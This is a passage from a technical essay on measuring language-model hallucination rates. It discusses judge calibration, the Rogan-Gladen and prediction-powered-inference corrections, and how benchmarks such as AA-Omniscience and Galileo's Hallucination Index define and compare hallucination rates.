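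The average also covers three different sets of questions. The small models hallucinated on 93% of the questions about common misconceptions, 74% of the Google queries and 2.5% of the multiple-choice science questions. The rate over all 600 responses is about 57%, so a detector that always gave a score of 0.57 would have an overall ECE of 0, even though its score would be far too low for the misconception questions and far too high for the science questions.

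### Six judges and five kinds of error

Decision models, a recent kind of judge, choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, from October 2026, tests five of them and OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items. For each item, the model judges whether a text contains one particular kind of error. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on texts with the error and the accuracy on texts without it.

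| Kind of error | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invents or overstates facts | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Departs from the context | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 78.9% |

The decision models cost 0.5% to 10% as much per item. Among them, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was best for invented facts, and Perplexity's pplx was best for the other four kinds.

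Two detectors with equal balanced accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistake. The test for departures from the context used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 35% of them labeled as hallucinated. pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A flag from pplx was right about 92% of the time, and one from gpt-6-sol about 64%. At a base rate of 3%, with the same error rates, these figures would fall to about 40% and 9%. In the test, gpt-6-sol was more reliable when it judged a response clean, as about 4% of the responses it cleared were hallucinated, compared with 15% for pplx.

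These figures depend on the RAGTruth labels being correct. Yu and colleagues rechecked what appears to be the same set of responses and found 1.68 times as many with hallucinations, which would be about 640 more than the 943 in the original labels. Some of gpt-6-sol's roughly 500 false alarms may therefore be real errors that the annotators missed, in which case the model's flags are more reliable than the test suggests.

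All six judges were overconfident on average. For four of the decision models, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.083 and 0.136. The ECE was 0.157 for gpt-6-sol and 0.187 for gpt-6-luna. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-luna wrongly flagged 70% of the clean responses, and it was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95.

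High confidence didn't guarantee that gpt-6-sol was right either, and 69% of its errors came with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. This is partly because it was that confident in 88% of its decisions. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, we would expect about 88% of its errors to fall in that range, so its confidence was somewhat informative. A decision model called clef was this confident in only 25% of its decisions, which included 10% of its errors. The two aren't fully comparable, because gpt-6-sol had to write out its probability estimates, while the decision models returned theirs as part of their normal output.

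Overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on which of the five decision models acted as the judge. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variance and the model for 15%. Developers therefore can't infer much about calibration on their own data from a provider's statement that its model is calibrated.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found a similar pattern in product recommendations. It asked four models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and counted how often they recommended items outside the catalogue. The models were underconfident with films, where at most 2.7% of recommendations were outside the catalogue, and overconfident with toys, where 49% to 61% were. We would expect this if stated confidence responds too little to changes in the base rate of hallucination.

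Uncalibrated confidence can still help decide which cases need a second opinion, because it only has to rank the cases well. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, pplx passed the 20% of RAGTruth responses about which it was least confident to another decision model, and balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%. The researchers chose the 20% share after seeing the results, but when they chose the share on separate data, an appreciable gain remained for this kind of error and for the two factual kinds.

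### Recalibration and the labels it needs

Recalibration converts scores into probabilities by fitting them to labelled responses. Valentin and colleagues list three common methods:

- Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin. In the example with 100 responses, it turns scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 into 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.
- Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, fits the curve p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)), where x is the score or its log-odds. It has only two numbers to estimate, a and b, so it needs fewer labels, but it can fit badly if the true relationship has another shape.
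- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It allows more shapes than the logistic curve but needs more labels.

The number b in the logistic curve also measures overconfidence. If x is the log-odds of the judge's stated probability, a calibrated judge has a = 0 and b = 1. If the judge's probabilities are too extreme, b is below 1. The median b for gpt-6-sol was 0.36. With that b and a = 0, a stated probability of 0.99 would become 0.84, and 0.90 would become 0.69.

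Even a score that doesn't look like a probability can be converted into one. Galileo's *Uncertainty* describes a score based on how uncertain the model was about each token (a word or part of a word) it generated. A response's score is the highest value among its tokens. Galileo says only that high values often correlate with hallucinations and describes no fit to labelled responses, so a value of 2, for example, can't be read as a probability. With enough labelled responses, a developer could fit a logistic curve to estimate what share of responses with that value are hallucinated. The curve might need to account for length, because a longer response has more tokens and so more chances of a high maximum.

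A ChainPoll score based on five votes has only six possible values, so binning requires six rates. Galileo now returns a true-or-false verdict for Correctness, which requires only two. But each rate still needs enough labelled responses to estimate it. In the example of the judge with firm false beliefs, about 67 of every 1,000 responses got five flags. A developer who labelled responses at random would need about 1,500 of them to find 100 with five flags, and the estimated hallucination rate of 27% would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Choosing responses by score and labelling, for example, 100 with each score requires fewer labels. This doesn't distort the rates, because each is calculated only from responses with the same score.

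Recalibration can't add information the score lacks. Valentin and colleagues recalibrated ten scores for trivia answers from Mistral, about 69% of which were correct. Predicting that base rate for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.214. Asking a model whether the answer contradicted established facts was barely better after recalibration, at 0.211. The best single score, from the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, reached 0.143, and a logistic regression that combined all ten reached 0.111.

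The calibrated score is also only a probability of whatever the labels record. In that experiment, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of text, so the score estimated the chance of a string match. A string match is close to factual correctness for short trivia answers but would not be for longer ones.

A detector trained on labelled examples can be well calibrated from the start. *KG-Guard* (2026) presents a classifier for answers drawn from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Without recalibration, the classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 on one test set and 0.023 on another. Its training set contained about 33,000 labelled examples from the same dataset as the second test set, so those training and test examples were probably very similar. Galileo's *Context Adherence Basic* describes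 an older version of Galileo's score that also came from a trained model, which "predicts the probability of Context Adherence". Such a score is easier to justify as a probability than a share of votes is, but only for responses like those in the training data.

### When the base rate changes

A recalibrated score depends on the base rate of hallucination in the responses used to fit it. Suppose a developer labels responses from an old model and finds hallucinations in 20% of all responses and 67% of those the judge flagged. The developer then switches to a better model with a base rate of 3%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, only 20% of flagged responses now contain a hallucination, but the software still reports 67%.

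If only the base rate has changed, the developer can correct the probability by multiplying the reported odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. In the example, this gives 2 × (3/97) / (20/80), or about 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. The developer needs to know the new base rate, and the judge must still flag the same share of hallucinated responses and the same share of clean ones. Those shares may well change with a new model. A better model probably makes fewer obvious errors, so the ones that remain may be harder to detect.

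Thresholds have the same problem. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the questions about common misconceptions, where 93% of responses were hallucinated. Averaged over the six methods, its F1 score was 0.85 on those questions and 0.06 on the science questions, where only five of 200 responses were hallucinated. Even the 0.85 is lower than the 0.96 that flagging every response to the misconception questions would have scored.

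### Calibration within each topic

A detector's scores can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every topic. Suppose that half of the chatbot responses with a score of 0.5 are about medicine and half are about sport. If 80% of the medical responses and 20% of the sport responses are hallucinated, the overall rate is 50%, which matches the score, but the score is far too low for medicine and far too high for sport.

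Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of several groups, which may overlap. A question about medical regulations, for example, can belong to both medicine and law. One algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest gap between the score and the observed hallucination rate, weighted by the number of responses in that combination. It replaces the score with the observed rate for those responses, then repeats the search until every gap is small.

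Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested this on answers from Qwen3 8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the Brier score was 0.233 before calibration. Ordinary binning reduced it to 0.137 and multicalibration by topic to 0.127.

Even within a topic, overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. Among answers about computer security with a predicted chance of being correct between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Adding groups based on features of the reasoning reduced the Brier score on all four datasets, to 0.112 on MMLU. This improvement only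 requires that the features help predict errors, even if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

The example also shows that the correct probability for a response depends on what we know about it. For a computer security answer, 75% is right if we know only the topic and the original score, but 50% is right if we also know that the reasoning considered several options. Both probabilities are calibrated for the groups they describe, but the second is more useful.

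Using more groups requires more labelled responses, because each combination of group and score must contain enough of them. Fedorova and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it requires labelled data representative of the intended use. They warn that a predictor fitted to trivia may work poorly on politics.

### When the probability reading is justified

It is reasonable to read a score as a probability of hallucination under these conditions:

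1. People have labelled a sample of responses from the same application, using the definition of hallucination that the user has in mind.
2. The developer has compared the scores with the observed rates, recalibrated them if necessary, and confirmed the result on labelled responses that played no part in the fitting.
3. The responding model, the judge, the prompts, the documents and the mix of questions have not changed much since then. After a significant change, the developer needs to check a new sample.
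4. The calibration also holds within any topic where someone will rely on the probability. A hospital can't use an average over all subjects to decide which medical answers to trust.

The original ChainPoll score did not come with such a check, and neither the share of votes nor the judge's stated confidence can replace one. Without labels, a developer can still use the scores to decide which responses to review first.

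## From single scores to a hallucination rate

A developer comparing two chatbots usually wants one number for each, such as the share of responses that contain a hallucination. Averaging the scores of many responses reliably gives this rate only if the scores are calibrated on those same responses.

### Why an average score is not a rate

In the last section's example of 100 labelled responses, the average score was 0.48, but only 33 of the responses were hallucinated. Reporting the average as a hallucination rate would overstate the true rate by 15 percentage points. The average of the recalibrated scores is 0.33, which matches the true rate.

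Recalibrated scores depend on the base rate, so calibrating on older responses isn't enough. Suppose a developer calibrates the detector that flags 80% of hallucinated responses and 10% of clean ones on a model with a true hallucination rate of 20%, then uses it on a model with a true rate of 3%. The average predicted probability of hallucination for the new model will be 12.7%, more than four times the true rate.

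Counting flags has a similar problem. This detector flags 10% of clean responses, so a chatbot that never hallucinated would appear to have a 10% hallucination rate.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works equally well for hallucinations. Let π be the true rate, f the share of responses that the detector flags, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. The flagged responses are either hallucinated or clean, so

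f = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first section's example, the detector with rates of 80% and 10% flagged 24% of the older summaries and 12.1% of ChatGPT's, while the true rates were 20% and 3%. A nearly sevenfold difference therefore looks like a twofold one. The formula recovers the true rates, since (24 − 10)/70 is 20% and (12.1 − 10)/70 is 3%.

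For this detector, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when the true rate is above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect judge model has such a crossing point, so the same judge can overstate one system's hallucination rate and understate another's.

We can apply the formula to Galileo's Correctness score. In the company's test, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it marked 72% of false responses and 6% of true ones as false. If it marks 10% of a chatbot's responses as false, the corrected rate is (10 − 6)/(72 − 6), or about 6%, provided that the judge has the same error rates on those responses as in the test.

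The formula can also give impossible answers. If our detector flags only 8% of a set of responses, the estimate is −2.9%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020), a letter about Covid-19 surveys, points out that this happens often. A negative estimate may be due to chance in a small sample, or to a false positive rate that is lower on these responses than on the ones used to measure it.

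No correction can help if the detector flags nothing. With f at zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever error rates we use. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge model flagged none.

### When the error rates are uncertain

Developers have to estimate a detector's error rates from labelled responses, and this adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. If the detector scores n responses, and people have labelled m₁ hallucinated and m₀ clean ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

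[f(1 − f)/n + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Scoring more responses shrinks only the first term. When hallucinations are rare, π² is tiny and (1 − π)² is close to 1, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate. If the detector is weak, TPR − FPR is close to zero, and dividing by it enlarges every term.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which the researchers estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

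The same thing happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the study of product recommendations. For films, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main results.

The method works as intended when there are enough labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, and measured its error rates with 200 labels. The method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whereas intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did.

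A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled responses that are hallucinated. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than that share. For a judge that is right about 90% of hallucinated responses and 90% of clean ones, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the judge is right less than about 85% of the time, the correction is never more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

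### Combining human labels with automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels more efficiently. It uses a small set of them to measure how far the automatic predictions shift an estimate, then adjusts for that shift (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023).

Suppose a detector flags 24% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. People label another 200, chosen at random from the same source, and find that 42 (21%) are hallucinated. The detector flags 50 of those 200 (25%), which is 4 percentage points too many. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts those 4 points from the 24% and estimates a hallucination rate of 20%. It doesn't need separate estimates of the true and false positive rates.

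An inaccurate detector can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem by giving the detector a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged share of the unlabelled set − flagged share of the labelled set)

With λ = 1, the method is the same as the original, and the estimate in the example is 21% + (24% − 25%), or 20%. With λ = 0, the method does not use the detector. The software sets λ to the value that should give the most precise estimate.

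*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method and proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. I applied the paper's formulas to the detector with rates of 80% and 10%. The table shows how many randomly chosen human labels each method needs, given unlimited unlabelled responses, to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone.

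| Method | True rate 20% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1,330 | 6,460 |
| Original PPI | 740 | 3,250 |
| PPI++ | 570 | 870 |

When the true hallucination rate is 20%, PPI++ needs 43% fewer labels, but at 3% it needs only 13% fewer, because most of the detector's flags are then false alarms and are weak evidence of the true rate. This detector therefore becomes less useful for measuring a chatbot's hallucination rate as the chatbot improves. At 3%, the other two methods would be much worse than having people label a random sample.

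The share of labels saved by PPI++ is the squared correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, extend this result to comparisons between two systems, where the relevant correlation is between the difference in the systems' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. They use it to rank machine translation metrics by how much human work each saves. A metric that tends to rank outputs backwards can also save labels, because squaring a negative correlation makes it positive. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for deciding, before a study begins, how many human labels to collect.

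### ARES and retrieval systems

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, used PPI to evaluate RAG systems. ARES works in three stages:

1. A language model writes questions and answers based on passages from the document collection. To provide bad examples, the software pairs some questions with answers to other questions and has the model write answers that contradict the passage.
2. These examples train three small judge models, which assess whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant to the question.
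3. The judges score the outputs of the RAG system, and PPI adjusts the averages using at least 150 human-labelled examples.

The researchers tested the faithfulness judge on two of the datasets that Rashkin and colleagues had labelled for attribution, with 200 human labels for each. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the responses in a set of conversations were faithful, when the true share was 45.8%. For news summaries, it estimated 83.5%, when the true share was 85.9%.

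These estimates are close, even though the judge was right about only 62.5% of the conversational responses. But their accuracy may come mostly from the human labels. An estimate from 200 labels alone would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for the conversations and 2.5 for the summaries, so errors of 2.0 and 2.4 points are no better than we would expect without a judge.

In its best-known result, ARES needed 78% fewer human labels than the baseline. For this test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues mixed good and bad examples to build nine artificial RAG systems with success rates from 70% to 90%. ARES used 300 labels in total, whereas the baseline used 150 for each system, or 1,350. On average, ARES still ranked the systems more accurately on the relevance of their passages and answers. The test did not cover faithfulness, because the datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations.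 ARES needed fewer labels because it used one set for all nine systems, which is not always safe.

### Reusing labels for another model

PPI can give a wrong estimate if the labels come from a model with a different hallucination rate from the one being measured. On responses with a true rate of 20%, our detector flags 4 percentage points too many. If a developer subtracts those 4 points from the 12.1% that it flags for a better model, they get 8.1%, although the true rate is 3%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 3% here, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it despite its lower precision.

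However, the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes the detector has the same error rates on both models. If its false positive rate is 12% on the better model and the developer still assumes 10%, the corrected hallucination rate is 5.8%, nearly twice the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which this reversed a comparison. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones than it was with Gemma's. TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, where a "positive" is an answer that the judge accepts. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

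| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates gave a far worse result than no correction. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ showed Gemma clearly ahead, though it overstated the lead.

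Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and publishing them with confidence intervals. If the rates clearly differ between models, nobody should apply one model's rates to another. Measuring them separately reduces the work that automatic scoring saves, because each new model needs some human labels of its own.

### Counting claims or responses

Even with a perfect detector, the hallucination rate depends on whether we count false claims or responses that contain at least one. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with n claims has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of containing at least one error.

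| Claims in the response | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

The same model has a hallucination rate of 2% if we count claims, and 45% if we count thirty-claim responses with at least one hallucinated claim. Asking for shorter answers would lower the second rate without making the model any more reliable about individual facts.

Errors often aren't independent, since a model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole biography wrong. Suppose every response has thirty claims and 2% of all claims are false. The share of responses with at least one error could be anywhere from 2%, if the errors are all in responses that are wrong throughout, to 60%, if no response has more than one. We can't convert between the two rates without knowing how the errors are distributed across responses.

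Response-level rates also ignore how serious an error is. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats an answer from RAGTruth as hallucinated if annotators marked even one passage in it, whether for a subtle addition or an obvious contradiction. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of 827 questions in Arabic, is more lenient. If a response answers the main question correctly but adds invented facts, it is classed as non-hallucinated and the additions are recorded separately as a "partial hallucination", though the same response would fail under a strict context adherence score.

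The Rogan-Gladen correction also requires the flagged share and the error rates to use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* measured how many defect patterns its judge found, but the judge flagged single turns of a conversation. The paper therefore presents its corrected rates, which are three to six times the reported ones, only as a rough illustration.

### What the errors are divided by

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains from 10. There are at least three ways to calculate its hallucination rate:

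| Errors divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30/100 | 30% |
| Questions it attempted | 30/90 | 33% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 30/40 | 75% |

The third is the definition in AA-Omniscience, a widely cited benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, with an instruction that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The company's page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives this formula:

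hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

A partial answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the right answer is "24.8". It counts in the denominator but not as an error.

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. It doesn't show how often users will see a wrong answer. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it is wrong on only 9% of questions. A model that declines to answer nearly every question can have a very low rate.

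Reports on the benchmark often blur this distinction. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and says that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on about 40% of questions.

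In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". This overstates how often it was wrong. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on at most 2.3%.

The formula can also mislead when we compare models. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, and concludes that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more". But a model with a rate of 86% that answered 80% of questions correctly would be wrong on about 17% of all questions, and so would a model with a rate of 28% that answered 40% correctly.

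Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. But it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarises a 2025 paper of the same title by Kalai and colleagues, who argue that common scoring rules encourage hallucination. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, so a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train models to do well on such tests will tend to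 produce models that guess.

OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how many. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, and when it is more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points. On SimpleQA, any penalty above about 0.04 points would put gpt-5-thinking-mini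 ahead.

The argument shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much hallucination this causes. A model can respond to a penalty for wrong answers only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In the first AA-Omniscience results, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, despite the instruction to abstain when unsure. The results don't show whether it had learned to guess from earlier training, as Kalai and colleagues would expect, or was confidently mistaken.

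Penalties can also reward excessive caution. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions, but a higher penalty would make abstaining more attractive.

The right penalty depends on the user. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a guess with a 40% chance of being right, because it is easy to check, but a pharmacist asking about a dose would not. If evaluators publish the shares of correct, wrong, partial and declined answers, readers can calculate all three hallucination rates and a net score with whatever penalty they choose.

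## Comparing scores from different kinds of task

A company may want to know whether its chatbot makes more things up when it answers from memory or from documents. Suppose the chatbot scores 0.80 for Correctness when answering from memory and 0.80 for Context Adherence when answering from documents. Although ChainPoll produced both scores, the company can't conclude from them that the chatbot is equally reliable on the two tasks.

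### When equal scores mean equal faults

Psychologists have the same problem when they give one test to different groups of people. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Similarly, we can compare hallucination scores across two kinds of task only if systems that are equally prone to the same fault have the same expected score on both.

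Suppose a chatbot hallucinates in 10% of its answers, whether or not it is given documents. With documents, the judge flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of clean ones, so it flags 17% of all answers. Without documents, the judge has nothing to check against and flags only 60% of hallucinated answers and 5% of clean ones, or 10.5% overall. The chatbot seems to do better without documents, although its true hallucination rate is the same.

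Tasks can differ in more than the judge's accuracy. The two scores may measure different properties, as Correctness and Context Adherence do. Longer answers give a model more chances to make a false claim. Difficulty also affects the score, so a chatbot that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will look worse on obscure questions than on easy ones, even though it has the same habit on both.

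Even when the judge has the same error rates on both tasks, its mistakes make differing base rates look closer than they are. Recalibrating the scores on one task doesn't solve this, since the resulting probabilities depend on that task's base rate.

Some comparisons need less than full invariance. If the judge takes ten points off every system's score on one task, we can't compare scores across tasks, but we can still compare the gap between two systems. If the judge gets only the order of the systems right, we can compare only their rankings.

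### Galileo's 2023 index

Galileo's first Hallucination Index ranked 11 models on three kinds of task. Sheth, Sanyal and Chatterji, in *Introducing the Hallucination Index*, explain which score went with which task:

| Task | Datasets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without documents | TruthfulQA, TriviaQA | Correctness |
| Questions with documents | NarrativeQA, DROP, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | Context Adherence |
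| Long texts | Open Assistant | Correctness |

For each dataset, Galileo averaged the ChainPoll scores of the responses. The score for a task is the average of its datasets' scores, so each dataset has equal weight.

*Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports top scores between 0.70 and 0.77 in two question-answering settings, one without documents and one with them. The first score estimates how often the judge thought the answers were true, and the second how often it thought the passages supported them. The questions also differed, since TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, while HotpotQA asks them to combine facts from several documents. The similar scores therefore don't show that documents made little difference to the best models.

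The index also used broader definitions than Galileo's product documentation. Sheth and colleagues write that Correctness captures logical and reasoning mistakes as well as factual ones, and that Context Adherence measures "reasoning abilities within provided documents". On DROP, a model can copy two numbers correctly from a passage but subtract them wrongly. That error lowers its score, but a developer would fix it differently from an invented number.

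The long-text ranking has the weakest support because it depends on Open Assistant alone, where ChainPoll had its lowest AUROC in the RealHall tests, 0.697. A judge that is worse at telling hallucinated responses from clean ones tends to pull the scores of good and bad models together, so small gaps in this ranking mean little. The ranking also has no other datasets to average out an error. If the judge scored Open Assistant responses 0.2 too low, the long-text score would fall by 0.2, whereas the same mistake on HotpotQA would lower the score for questions with documents by 0.05.

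NarrativeQA is a surprising choice because Friel and Sanyal had rejected it for RealHall over its unanswerable questions. Galileo's account of the index does not mention fixing this problem. GPT-4 had marked 12% of the NarrativeQA reference answers as hallucinated. If the judge wrongly failed the same share of the models' NarrativeQA answers, every model would lose about three points on questions with documents. That would hardly affect the ranking within the task, but it would affect any comparison with the other two tasks. The ranking could shift, however, if some models guessed at the unanswerable questions and others declined.

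Galileo defends the index mainly by citing human checks. Sheth and colleagues say the company invested in thousands of human evaluations across every task type and dataset. Galileo's *Hallucination Index* describes the results as "an LLM based score and not a human evaluation score" and acknowledges that researchers have no consistent set of metrics for hallucination. The company advises developers to find the task closest to their own application, pick the three best models for it, add any others that look promising, and test them all on their own data.

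This is good advice, and it fits an index that ranks models separately for each task. The human checks are less helpful for comparing tasks. If Galileo published the judge's error rates on each task, readers could correct the scores and then compare them across tasks. Instead, its pages give an average AUROC over all of RealHall. A later version of that table lists ChainPoll at 0.86 and random guessing at 0.60. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, so the column contains either an error or some other measure.

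### The 2024 index and its "sweet spot"

For the next edition, Galileo dropped the tasks without documents and tested 22 models on contexts of three lengths. Most models did best on medium-length contexts. The DeepLearning.AI item suggested that perhaps developers should give models more context than they seem to need.

But the test itself changed between short and medium contexts, as Galileo's *Methodology* shows:

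| | Short | Medium and long |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Under 5,000 | 5,000 to 25,000, and 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Texts | Four public datasets, including DROP and HotpotQA, and two private ones | Recent annual reports that a company filed with US regulators |
| What the model must do | Combine facts, calculate, answer search queries | Find one passage that contains the answer |
| How the response is scored | ChainPoll with GPT-4o | A language model checks whether the response contains the answer |

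(Another part of the same page says that ChainPoll scored all the responses, so the last row is less certain than the others.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overall winner, scored 0.97 on short contexts and 1.0 on medium and long ones. Qwen2 72B rose from 0.95 on short contexts to 1.0 on medium ones. The difference in task probably explains these increases better than length does, since finding one stated fact is easier than the arithmetic in DROP. The scoring may also have been more lenient on the longer contexts. A response that gives the right figure but adds an invented detail would pass a check for the answer, but should fail a check for context adherence.

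One of Galileo's design rules counts against the sweet spot. The rule was that models should always answer the annual-report question correctly when the context is short, so that any failure at longer lengths would be due to length. If the models met that rule, they already scored 1.0 on this task at short lengths and could not score higher at medium lengths.

The comparison between medium and long contexts is sounder because the task stayed the same. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 1.0 to 0.92, which is some evidence, though thin, that it had trouble with very long contexts. Galileo placed the passage at 20 positions in each of four long contexts, 80 trials in all, so a score of 0.92 corresponds to about six failures. Galileo also kept the question the same to isolate the effect of position, so the trials provide little evidence about other questions.

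Galileo could have tested the sweet spot directly by adding unrelated text to the short DROP passages until they reached 10,000 tokens. The questions and the scoring would then have been the same at both lengths.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

Benchmarks from different organisations can also rank models in opposite orders. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of difficult questions, and HalluHard, an academic benchmark, both report a "hallucination rate".

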